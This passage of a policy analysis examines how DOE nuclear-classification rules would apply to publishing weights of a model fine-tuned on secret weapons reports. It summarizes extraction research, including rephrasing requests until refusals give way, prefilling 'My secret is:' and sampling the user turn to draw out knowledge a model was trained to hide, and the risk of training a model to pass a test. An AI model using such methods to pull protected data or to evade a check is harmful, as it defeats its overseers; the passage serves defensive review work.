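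*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a weapon dimension that appears in 200 reports than one that appears in a single table. DOE's testers would have an advantage over outsiders because they could prompt the model with the opening paragraphs of the secret reports.

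Safeguards that make a model refuse requests do not reliably prevent extraction of its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and Cooper (2026) tested four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They first checked whether a model would continue a short passage from a book, sometimes varying the request many times until one version got past the safeguards. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They concluded that extraction of copyrighted training data remained a risk despite the safeguards.

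Publishing the weights gives a questioner more options. Developers teach a model the format of a chat in the later stages of training, and anyone who has the weights can control exactly how that format is used. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used this control and found that models with public weights repeat many of the prompts from those later stages. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own reports also adds them late in training. The paper also looked for text that matched the training data in meaning and structure but not word for word. This is closer to what DOE would need, because classified information is still classified when it is paraphrased.

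A tester with the weights can also measure memorization without waiting for the model to produce a passage. The probability of a whole passage $y$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each token in turn:

$$P(y \mid p) = P(y_1 \mid p) \times P(y_2 \mid p, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_{50} \mid p, y_1, \ldots, y_{49})$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, a 50-token passage has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. Someone sampling answers would see it about once in 200 tries. At 38 percent per token, the probability falls to about $10^{-21}$. Someone making a billion attempts a second would wait more than 30,000 years, on average, to see the passage once.

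Even such a tiny probability can be evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared the probabilities of passages in a model's training data with those of similar text that the model had never seen. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, they tested passages from books and counted a 50-token passage as memorized if its probability exceeded a threshold between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, because the unseen text stayed below that. The weights can therefore hold measurable traces of a passage even if no realistic number of questions would make the model produce it. Part 1045 leaves open the legal question of whether DOE should treat those traces as something the weights "contain."

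The comparison with unseen text also keeps testers from overestimating how much a model has memorized. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to complete Wikipedia passages, it produced the correct next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of the passages it was trained on. It did the same for about 1.8 percent of comparable unseen passages, because some phrases are easy to predict.

In another experiment, the researchers searched for and found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous hockey quotation. The same method also made it produce something a basketball player said in 2026, long after its training ended. Testers who already know a secret could likewise find a prompt that makes a model produce it, and wrongly conclude that the model had learned it in training.

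For a weapons model, the laboratory could set aside some reports before training and use them for comparison. Suppose the model assigns a secret passage from its training data a higher probability than any of 999 passages from those reports. If the secret passage was otherwise comparable to the others and training on it had no effect on its probability, it would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

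An answer can be Restricted Data (RD) even if the model memorized nothing, so DOE would care about correct answers whatever the comparison showed. DOE would mainly learn from the comparison whether the model answered correctly because it was trained on the secret reports.

### Finding knowledge that a model withholds

A model that refuses to answer, or says it doesn't know, may still have the information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide information so they could test ways of uncovering it. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They fine-tuned another copy to treat the user as female, for example, while denying that it knew the user's gender. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow coded instructions without revealing them.

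The secret word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but the model inferred it from 300 conversations containing hints and guesses. A DOE reviewer who searched the training documents for the word would have found nothing, even though the model had learned it.

The researchers then gave a smaller language model the results of various tests and had it guess the secret. In every case, the best methods used only the tested model's inputs and outputs. One method was to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Another was to have it write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Anyone with the weights can do both, so a laboratory that tested only ordinary questions would miss some of the easiest ways to extract a secret.

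The experiment was easier than a real review in one way, because the kind of secret was known in advance. For example, the guessing model only had to choose between two genders. DOE would have a similar advantage when testing for a known guide topic, but not when looking for a new secret that the model under review had put together from unclassified facts.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the secret-word model, in which the researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by using interpretability tools. One tool, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would predict if it stopped after an intermediate layer. A word can rank highly at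 that layer but be missing from the final answer. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates the network's internal activity into many patterns, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. In the later experiment, these tools consistently improved the guesses but worked less well than the best questioning methods.

Both tools examine the activity that a particular prompt produces, so a reviewer still has to choose a prompt. Researchers can also often find the layers that matter most for recalling a fact, and sometimes change the weights there so that the model gives a different answer, but they start with a fact they already know. No current method can list all the information stored in a large model's weights. A reviewer would need such a list to treat a weight file like a report.

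Interpretability tools could still help a reviewer understand a refusal. If a model responds "I don't know" when asked for a weapon's dimension, but its middle layers strongly predict the correct number, DOE has good reason to keep the weights classified. If the tools find nothing in those layers, the information may be in a form they don't detect, or the prompt may not have activated it.

A laboratory might try to remove secret information before testing through unlearning, which is additional training meant to stop a model from producing particular information. A small amount of further training, called relearning, often brings some of that information back, so the model can pass a test and still disclose a secret after somebody fine-tunes it. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during the original training, gives a mathematical limit on each document's influence on the model,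 but the limit is weaker for a fact that appears in many documents.

### Government tests with classified questions

Testing a model for nuclear secrets often requires questions that are themselves secret. For example, asking whether a part is 30 or 40 millimeters thick reveals that the answer is probably one of the two. A laboratory would have to run these tests on a copy of the model on a classified network, using testers with the right clearances. The test records would also be classified.

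In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House (2024) told DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to develop facilities for rapid testing of AI models, including tests that used RD. DOE was to complete its first evaluation of an advanced model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, it would test the model both as supplied and after fine-tuning that might make it more capable. It also had to report to the President at least once a year and recommend any action needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure of RD.

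This was the closest the government had publicly come to checking models under the Atomic Energy Act. The memorandum also directed DOE and other agencies to consider how AI might affect declassification decisions, because AI could extract information from redacted documents. It didn't give a standard for deciding whether a model's weights were classified.

The mandate ended in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text gives DOE several jobs, such as helping companies protect their AI technology, but doesn't include nuclear testing of models. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may assign that work to DOE. The Defense Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard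 methods for testing AI used in national security.

Testing doesn't depend on the old mandate. NNSA began testing Claude about six months before it, and the Department of Energy's *AI* page describes NNSA as leading the government's tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. In May 2026 the Commerce Department made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. That is sensible, because a refusal can hide information the model contains.

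Other recent programs have a different focus. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In August the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

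NNSA's facilities may also limit testing. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists limited AI infrastructure as a reason NNSA couldn't evaluate models rapidly. It describes a $28.4 million investment that started in December 2025 and also covers wildfire monitoring and radiological emergencies.

These government tests measure how much a model could help someone cause nuclear harm. A model that gives a bomb maker no significant help could still reveal a secret about where the United States once stored its weapons. A release review would therefore need questions about every relevant guide topic, including mundane ones.

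### What zero disclosures means

Suppose a laboratory asks a model $n$ questions and finds no secret in any of the answers. The true disclosure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that the test missed it. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of disclosing a secret, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time is the solution to

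$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate, so a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

Suppose the laboratory tests 100 guide topics with 1,000 prompts each, for a total of 100,000. If every answer is clean, the upper bound for any single topic is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. The upper bound for the average across all the topics is 3/100,000, or 0.003 percent. The second figure is lower, but it would be consistent with one topic that leaked 0.3 percent of the time and 99 that never leaked.

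A published model might answer a million questions in a short time:

| Clean test | Upper bound on disclosure rate | Expected disclosures in a million similar questions, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts on one topic | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 prompts spread over 100 topics | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million prompts | 0.0001% | 1 |

The figures in the last column are worst cases, and the true number could be zero. But the laboratory would need three million clean answers to bring the bound down to one disclosure per million, and 300 million to do the same for each of the 100 topics separately. If the laboratory wants to be 95 percent confident about all 100 topics at once, the bound for each topic rises from 0.3 percent to about 0.76 percent with 1,000 prompts per topic.

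Someone also has to check the answers. If each one took as long to review as a page of an old report, a declassifier who reviewed 200 a day would need about two years to read 100,000 of them, before any second review. Software would be much faster, but the calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every disclosure. If a program missed 5.2 percent of disclosures at random, the bound would rise only slightly, from 3/$n$ to about 3.2/$n$. But the laboratory would have no bound for any kind of disclosure the program always missed, such as secrets expressed as ratios.

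### Why determined questioners do better

The rule of three works when future questions resemble the test questions and each test question is an independent attempt. Test prompts may not be independent even before anyone tries to defeat the model. If a laboratory writes ten questions about a topic and rewords each one 100 times, the model may treat all versions of a question alike. In the worst case, the laboratory would learn no more from the 1,000 prompts than from ten, and the bound would be about 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

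Even an unskilled questioner is more likely to obtain a fact by asking more questions. Suppose a model discloses a fact in 0.3 percent of its answers, the highest rate consistent with a test of 1,000 prompts that found no disclosures. Someone who asks another 1,000 independent questions has a 95 percent chance of getting the fact at least once.

A skilled questioner can do much better by learning from each answer. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them at random will probably need thousands of attempts. If each dial clicks at the right number, the thief needs at most 40. A questioner may notice that a model refuses one wording but partly answers another, and build the next question on that. Ahmed and Cooper took this kind of approach when they found an opening that worked and then asked for more of the book. Someone who finds a prompt that reliably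 produces a secret can also share it, and every later user can then succeed on the first try.

Random prompts give no useful estimate of how often such a person would succeed. Skilled testers with access to the weights would give a better estimate, but once the laboratory published the model, other people could keep trying for years with better tools.

If a model gives the correct dimension once in 1,000 answers and 50 different wrong ones the rest of the time, an outsider may have no way to pick out the right one. DOE might reasonably consider this model less harmful than one that gives the right answer every time. But an expert could rule out many of the wrong answers with ordinary physics, and a tester who knows the secret may underestimate how easily someone else could do this.

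A test can prove that a model discloses a secret, but not that the secret is absent from the weights. If an answer contains a classified dimension, and the testers can show that it didn't come from their prompt or a lucky guess, that one answer is enough to stop a release, even if a hundred thousand others are clean. If the testers find no such answer, DOE would have only an upper bound on how often similar questions would produce a secret that its checkers could recognize. It would need other evidence about what the weights contain.

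## Taking one model through the review, step by step

Suppose a weapons laboratory takes a public language model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes all of them on two million pages of its own reports. The reports contain RD, FRD and NSI, and the most sensitive are marked Secret RD. The laboratory, which a contractor runs for NNSA, wants to publish the new weights so that universities can use the model to study nuclear waste and materials.

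DOE has published no procedure for such a request. The steps below are reconstructed from Part 1045 and DOE's orders, and classified guidance could change some of them. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, still lists Order 475.2B as current.

The model could have room for all the text in the reports, which takes up 6 gigabytes at about 3,000 characters a page. Researchers measured storage rates of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight in small models. At those rates, 70 billion weights could store 7 to 31.5 gigabytes. The original training would already have used much of that space, and the rates may not hold for a model this large. Still, the laboratory could not argue that a particular page must be missing because the model had no room for it.

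### Working-paper status

Under the eCFR text of Part 1045, the engineer who runs the training must first mark the unreviewed weights as a working paper. To choose the level and category, the engineer needs a list of the training reports and their classifications. The list gives Secret RD as a minimum. The right marking could be higher, because a large compilation of Secret facts can be Top Secret, and nobody has reviewed these two million pages as a compilation.

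The number of files is a bigger problem than the marking. At two bytes per weight, each saved copy of the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a training run that saved 20 copies would leave 2.8 terabytes of working papers. An early copy might reproduce a passage that the final one doesn't, so a decision to release the final copy would not clear the others.

### The laboratory's derivative classifier

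Once the limits on working papers run out, an RD Derivative Classifier must review the model. The classifier needs the list of training reports, guides that cover their subjects, and the results of any tests. Since the reports cover many subjects, the laboratory would probably need several classifiers.

This step works well if testers obtain a secret production rate and can show that it came from the weights. A classifier finds the topic on production rates and marks the model Secret RD, as they would a report.

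Suppose, though, that the first tests find nothing. The classifier compares statements with guide topics, and the weights contain no statements to compare. A clean test result doesn't match any topic either, so it gives the classifier no authority to call the model unclassified.

The classifier might try to use the training reports as the basis for classifying the model. This requires portion markings, which many reports containing RD lack. Part 1045 also requires a list of sources to accompany every copy, and that list could have up to 200,000 entries if the reports average ten pages each.

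### Referral for want of a guide topic

Because no topic applies, the classifier sends the question through the laboratory's classification officer and NNSA to the Director of the Office of Classification, who first decides whether existing guidance already covers the information. To do this properly, the Director would need the training records, the test results and a working copy of the model on a classified network. The rule depends on someone being able to identify the information in question, but nobody knows which facts the weights retain. The Director could correctly reply that existing guides classify the weapon facts in the reports, and the laboratory would still not know whether the model contained those facts.

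### The initial determination

Part 1045 lets the Director answer that question. When no guidance exists, the Director may determine that information is RD "or that the matter contains RD", and the second power would cover a weight file.

Under the U.S. Department of Energy's Order 475.2B, the Director would need NNSA's Chief of Defense Nuclear Security to concur in classification decisions about RD for which NNSA is responsible. If NNSA's Administrator disputes a final determination, the Deputy Secretary of Energy resolves the disagreement.

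One question is whether the weights contain secrets already in DOE's guides. A separate question is whether the model has combined facts into new information that should be RD. For new information, the rule about significant doubt favors the laboratory.

That rule doesn't help the laboratory with the known secrets. Everyone may agree that a weapon dimension needs protection but disagree about whether the weights contain it. Part 1045 gives no standard of proof for deciding whether they do. A tester might report a 10 percent chance that the dimension is recoverable, but the regulation has no marking for a file that is 10 percent likely to contain RD. Suppose the Director relies on the training records and decides that the model contains Secret RD.

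### A proposal to declassify the facts

The laboratory could then ask the head of EHSS to declassify the underlying facts. Order 475.2B requires an employee's proposal to describe the information and give a reason, although Part 1045 makes the reason optional. Because "everything the model learned" would not be a usable description, the laboratory would have to list the classified facts that its reports contain, with evidence that DOE could publish each one without undue risk.

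Part 1045 also lets people propose a systematic review of a collection or subject area if there is enough public interest. A systematic review would suit an archive better than thousands of separate proposals. The laboratory would have to notify the Office of Classification of any declassification review of more than 25,000 pages, and the archive's review would be 80 times that size.

This step can work for a narrow subject, such as waste storage at one closed plant. It fails for this model because the archive also contains weapon designs. If DOE declassified 900 of 1,000 secrets in the reports, the laboratory would still have to show that none of the other 100 was in the weights.

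### Decisions with other agencies

DOE and the Defense Department would have to agree to declassify the FRD. The laboratory's classification officer would normally coordinate with other agencies on any NSI that belongs to them. If any reports contained information from a foreign government, such as Britain's, the Director of the Office of Classification would handle the coordination.

DOE can send each agency the relevant pages of a paper report and black out whatever an agency won't release. It can't send the Defense Department only the model weights that hold information about deployments. Officials at each agency would need access to the whole model, including RD they may have no need to know, and one agency's refusal would block the release of all 70 billion weights.

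Even if somebody removed all the RD, the model would still contain NSI. Part 1045 would then require portion markings on the model, but a weight file has no portions to mark. Waiting for the NSI to reach its 25-year declassification date wouldn't solve the problem while the model still contained RD.

The U.S. Code's requirement to check DOE documents for RD before release probably applies to the model's weight file too. Order 475.2B defines a document as "any recorded information", whatever the medium. That definition doesn't determine what "document" means in the statute, but DOE would have trouble arguing that a weight file is a document under its own order and not under the statute.

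### Review for public release

Before publication, the Director of the Office of Classification or another authorized DOE official must review the model. Because the model is now classified, it also needs the usual two reviewers. They would need the training records, the results of extraction tests by skilled people with full access to the weights, and a comparison with reports that the laboratory kept out of training.

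Even very good test results might not be enough to release the model. Part 1045 requires declassifiers to base their decisions on classification guides, and no public guide topic lists a test score as a reason to release a file. So two declassifiers could be convinced that the model was safe and still lack a basis for signing.

Redaction doesn't solve this. Order 475.2B defines redaction as a process that leaves classified portions "irretrievably removed", and it requires a second person to compare the redacted copy with the bracketed original. Unlearning is the nearest equivalent for a model, but relearning can restore some of the removed information. A second person also can't confirm that all the classified information is gone by comparing two sets of weights.

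Part 1045 also treats risk differently at this step. The head of EHSS can declassify a fact despite some risk, as long as the risk isn't undue. But a declassifier reviewing a file must decide whether it contains or reveals a classified fact, with no allowance for a small chance that it does. This difference rarely matters for a report, because a reader can check whether a classified fact is there, but testing a model can at best show that the chance is small.

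### Marking the result

If DOE approved the release, the laboratory could include a text file with the weights that contains the usual notice, giving the declassifier's name, the guide and the date. Crossing out the old markings while keeping them legible would be easy on a cover page but awkward in a file name.

The larger problem is that the declassifier has no guide to cite. The laboratory would also need to record exactly which file DOE had approved, for example with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Another saved copy with nearly the same weights would still be classified.

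DOE's marking rules are changing. Order 475.2B relies on an older security order for some of its marking requirements, and DOE canceled that older order in August for facilities covered by a new security order. Contractors must still follow the old requirements until DOE changes their contracts. The new order relies more on security plans written for each site, so a laboratory could put instructions for storing weights in its plan, although an approved plan would not declassify anything.

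### Challenges, requests and appeals

If DOE refused, the engineer could file a classification challenge and appeal as far as the head of EHSS. The engineer would need evidence that the weights do not contain the secrets, which the laboratory has so far failed to produce.

A university researcher could try mandatory declassification review. The bar on requests for weapon design matter might not apply to this model, because some of its training reports contained NSI. The researcher would have to argue that the model itself contains NSI in order to get its weapon design information reviewed.

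DOE would then have to review the model file line by line, although the file isn't divided into lines. If DOE had reviewed the same information within the past two years, it could rely on its earlier decision. The regulation doesn't specify whether a retrained model counts as the same information, so if a laboratory replaced its model every year, DOE might review every new version or none of them.

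The researcher could appeal the NSI decision to the interagency panel, but only after DOE deleted the RD. Nobody can be sure that the RD has been deleted from the weights, so DOE might never be able to send the model to the panel.

A request under the Freedom of Information Act leads to the same review. The researcher would have 90 days to appeal a denial to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, although Part 1045 still names the head of EHSS as the appeal authority for RD.

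### Secrets that answers and refusals could confirm

A released model trained on the laboratory's reports could also reveal which public claims about nuclear weapons are true. The "no comment" rule forbids the staff to confirm such claims.

Suppose books and websites give four different figures for a closed plant's yearly output. The original public model assigns each figure a probability of 25 percent. After fine-tuning, the model assigns 70 percent to one figure and 10 percent to each of the others. Anyone can download both models and compare them, and the change is good evidence that the laboratory's reports support the figure that rose to 70 percent. That confirmation would be new information, even though all four figures were already public.

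Training the model to refuse such questions could create another leak. If it discusses 19 materials at a plant and refuses to discuss the twentieth, a user learns which one is sensitive. Thousands of refusals could reveal the outline of DOE's classification guides, some of which are classified themselves. Someone with the weights could also measure how likely the model was to refuse each question, even if it never actually refused.

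DOE can avoid this problem with documents by refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists when its existence is classified. The equivalent for a model would be to refuse every question on a broad subject, including harmless ones. That would hide the boundary better, but universities would get a less useful model, and anyone could fine-tune the published weights to weaken the refusals.

Training the model to give a wrong output figure would be no safer. Someone could compare the retrained model with the original and find which figure the laboratory had tried to hide. The wrong figure would also mislead the researchers for whom the laboratory had published the model.

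A correct answer from an official model might also count as a disclosure credible enough to make DOE consider declassification. A laboratory's own model sounds authoritative, but language models also produce false figures. DOE could reasonably argue that the model's answer was not an official statement, but outsiders with other evidence to check it against could still confirm it themselves.

### Applying the seven criteria

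The criteria in Part 1045 apply to information, so DOE would have to apply them to the facts in the reports and to any new combinations. The results could differ widely within the same model:

| Criterion | Old production rate at a closed plant | Detailed dimension of a weapon part |
|---|---|---|
| Already widely known | Perhaps, if outside estimates are good | Probably not |
| Would jeopardize US weapons | Unlikely | Possibly, if the weapon is in service |
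| Would help other countries' weapons programs | Probably little | Potentially a great deal |
| Would help terrorists | Probably little | Possibly, especially for a simple design |
| Would harm foreign relations | Probably little | Allies might object |
| Would benefit the public | Helps historians and cleanup planners | Little benefit outside weapons work |
| Would help government programs | Could make many old records easier to release | Little |

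DOE might well declassify the production rate and keep the dimension secret. In a report, it could publish the rate and black out the dimension. With this model, it can't release one without the other, so the reasons for keeping the dimension secret also prevent it from releasing the production rate this way.

The wide-knowledge criterion is particularly hard to apply to combinations of facts, because each fact may be easy to find while very few people know the combination. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. By their account, the government classified the design.

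The laboratory has a serious argument that releasing the model would bring benefits. A good model could help university scientists find old experiments, help cleanup workers understand what a plant buried, and save the laboratories the cost of building separate tools. Outside researchers could also find errors in the model that the laboratory had missed.

However, Part 1045 counts the benefit of publishing the information under review. Most of the benefits above come from unclassified material in the reports, and the laboratory could provide many of them without publishing a weapon dimension. To use the benefit criteria well, the laboratory would have to show what the classified reports add. The waste records might add a lot, but it is hard to think of a public benefit from the weapon designs that would outweigh the help they would give another country's weapons program.

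### How permanence changes the judgment

Publishing the weights would be permanent in practice, as Zhang and Henderson emphasize. Declassifying a fact is also permanent in practice, and DOE has done that many times. But unlike an official declassifying a production rate, who knows what the public will learn, an official releasing this model doesn't know which secrets might come out and has to consider future extraction methods as well as current ones.

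Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody finds a way to extract a useful secret from the weights. The chance that it happens within ten years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real chance might be far lower or might fall as interest in the model fades. But a test before release measures only what testers can do at the time. DOE would have to judge the harm over the period when the secrets remained useful, which could be many decades for a weapon design.

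Keeping the model at the laboratory for five years has some value, because better extraction methods may reveal a secret while DOE can still stop the release. But the delay also means five years of lost research, and the model will probably be obsolete by then.

DOE can't use this argument without limit, because extraction methods will always be better in five years, and the same reasoning could justify withholding any model forever. Part 1045 also forbids officials from delaying the release of information that needs no protection. DOE can point to specific secrets that justify caution with a model trained on weapon designs, but it would need a better reason than the possibility of unknown future methods to withhold one trained only on declassified waste reports.

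### Five ways to adapt the system

DOE could change how it reviews models in at least five ways. Two of these resemble Zhang and Henderson's calls for official thresholds and evaluation guidance, but the specific versions below, like the other three changes, are inferences from the rules.

| Adaptation | Fit with current law | Change needed | Evidence needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
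| Classify weights by their training data | Good before review, weaker as a final rule | None for a presumption; probably an amendment to Part 1045 for a fixed rule | List of training documents and their markings | Keeps harmless models secret and misses secrets assembled from public facts |
| Write a guide topic or bulletin for models | Good | None | Research on what different kinds of training leave in weights | A general topic may not fit a particular model |
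| Use a question set with a pass mark | Good as evidence, doubtful as the only test | Probably an amendment to Part 1045 | Questions on every relevant topic, plus attempts by skilled testers | A model can pass and still contain a secret |
| Keep classified fine-tuning in a separate module | Good | None | Proof that the public part never learned from classified data | Doesn't help a model whose weights are already mixed |
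| Release reviewed outputs and keep the weights | Good | None for outputs that people review | Ordinary review of each output, and of the collection | The public doesn't get the model |

None of these necessarily requires Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. The Act allows publication that poses no undue risk and lets DOE write most of the procedure. A fixed rule based on training data is the most likely to face a legal objection, because the Act protects data about nuclear weapons and the rule would cover some files that contain no such data.

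If DOE classified weights by their training data, the model in the invented case would be Secret RD, and the laboratory could not publish it until DOE had declassified everything classified in the reports. This rule is a sensible starting point for a model trained on weapon designs. If DOE used it as a presumption, a laboratory could still try to show that a particular model had learned nothing secret.

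A guide topic is the most useful change DOE could make without amending any law or rule, because it would give declassifiers something to cite. One topic might treat models fine-tuned on weapon design reports as Secret RD unless the Director decides otherwise. Another might treat a model as unclassified if its laboratory trained it only on officially released reports and experts found no classified combinations in its answers. NNSA would have to concur in any guidance on its information. These lines would be difficult to draw because two models trained on the same reports can retain different information.

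A pass mark would make decisions more consistent. DOE already samples its classifiers' decisions every year using standard statistical methods, so the idea would be familiar. But it uses those samples to check the quality of past decisions, not to authorize the release of documents that nobody reviewed. To let a model pass with a small remaining chance of disclosure, DOE would probably have to define "contains or reveals" for models in Part 1045.

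The test could also be enormous. With 1,000 prompts for each of the 3,374 NSI topics in DOE's 2022 review, the model would produce about 3.4 million answers. One person checking 200 answers a day, 240 days a year, would need about 70 years. That is more than the 62.5 person-years it would take to review the two million training pages, so this adaptation depends on software that can reliably recognize secrets. The laboratory's developers shouldn't see the prompts in advance, because they might train the model to pass the test without removing the secrets it contains.

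The Department of Energy (DOE) withdrew a rule that would have prevented amendments from extending an existing regulation's expiry date. If DOE adopts the identical companion proposal, a new definition for models added to Part 1045 by amendment could expire with the rest of that part.

Putting the classified material in a separate module follows the same principle as putting it in a classified addendum. The laboratory cannot do this with its current model because training has already changed all 70 billion weights. It would have to start again from the public model and train one module on the unclassified reports and another on the classified ones. The laboratory could publish the unclassified module, but only after a review, as with an unclassified chapter taken from a secret report. Retraining only on reviewed, unclassified reports would produce much the same model for release without a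 classified module.

Releasing outputs requires the least change, because reviewers can read them. The laboratory could have the model write summaries of old waste records, send each summary to the usual two reviewers, and publish the ones they approve. It would also need to review the summaries as a collection.

A public chatbot would be much harder to fit into the rules, because its answers would reach users before any reviewer saw them. The one-time review that DOE allows for programs with consistent output wouldn't help, because a language model can answer the same question in different ways. The laboratory would probably have to limit public access to answers that people had already reviewed.
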